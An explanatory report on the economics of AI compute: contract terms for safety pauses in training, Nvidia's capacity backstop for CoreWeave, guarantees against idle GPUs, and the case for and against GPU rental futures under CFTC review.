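A safety pause would be hard to define in the contract. A developer with too many chips would be tempted to claim a safety problem whenever rents fell. To prevent this, the contract could require the developer to stop training on all its clusters, not just the expensive ones, and have an outside auditor confirm the problem. Lenders would also have to accept a six-month gap in payments, and might require the provider to keep a cash reserve to cover it.

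### Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave

A backstop shifts the risk of idle chips to a third party. In September 2025, CoreWeave disclosed that Nvidia had agreed to buy any capacity CoreWeave could not sell to its customers until April 2032, subject to conditions. The agreement had an initial value of $6.3 billion. Spread evenly over the period, that is about $80 million a month, enough to rent roughly 44,000 GPUs at $2.50 per GPU-hour.

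Nvidia bears the cost if CoreWeave's chips sit idle. It also gains from the promise, because a neocloud with less to fear from unsold capacity can borrow more and buy more Nvidia chips. An ordinary guarantor would not have this incentive and would charge a fee.

Nvidia's promise to buy unsold capacity protects CoreWeave rather than its customers. While OpenAI owes rent on a cluster, that capacity counts as sold, so Nvidia does not have to buy it even if OpenAI has stopped using it. The promise could still help OpenAI indirectly, since CoreWeave might accept a smaller exit payment if Nvidia had to buy the returned capacity. But Nvidia might argue that its promise did not cover capacity that CoreWeave had voluntarily taken back.

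A developer could try to buy a guarantee that someone would rent its chips during a pause. Suppose a guarantor promised to rent 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour each for a six-month pause. If the market rent had dropped to $1.50, the guarantor would lose $219 million. With a 10 per cent chance of a pause over three years, it would need a fee of at least $22 million. The guarantor would also need permission to use the chips. Nvidia would be an obvious candidate, but if several developers paused together, it would have to pay for their idle chips just as its own sales were falling.

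### Objections to GPU futures

Chips go out of date quickly. Nexithon Technologies argues that it is easy to build an exchange but hard to design a deliverable contract that survives the next generation of chips. The last of CME's planned H100 contracts would have expired in September 2029, six and a half years after the chip reached customers. But ageing is part of what a seller hedges against, because the futures pay out if new chips make H100s cheaper to rent. Finding buyers is the harder problem, because each new chip needs its own contract, which splits trading into smaller markets. The newest chips will usually be the last to get a contract.

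Poor standardisation is a more serious objection. The CFTC suspects that computing capacity is not yet uniform or liquid enough to support a normal futures market. When CME Group announced its contracts in May, it acknowledged that prices varied widely between providers, regions and contracts, but presented this as a reason to create a trusted market. A public benchmark would make prices easier to compare but would not remove the differences between clusters.

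GPU-hours also can't be stored. An oil trader can buy a barrel today and keep it to sell later, which ties futures prices to current ones. 杨, in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, points out that this link does not exist for computing, because an hour that nobody uses is gone. Electricity is also hard to store, yet it has a large futures market, and Zhang cites it as a precedent for GPUs. According to EconoTimes, he argues that physical delivery, standard products and transparent prices helped support financial trading in electricity. Megawatt-hours at the same point on the grid are much alike, and grid operators publish prices there, but GPU rentals have neither advantage.

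Nvidia sells both the H100 and the B200, and it decides how many successors to ship and when. A few large cloud companies also control much of the supply, and the CFTC worries that dominant companies could manipulate prices. Supporters of futures can reasonably argue that customers have more reason to hedge a price that one company can move, and that oil futures trade heavily even though a cartel of producers influences the price. But neither point makes the settlement price harder to manipulate.

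*CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that the CFTC had received more than 100 responses to its questions by 29 October. One question was how to judge whether the market needs limits on the size of each trader's position. A low limit would make manipulation harder, but it could also prevent a developer from selling 300,000 contracts unless the exchange exempted it as a genuine hedger.
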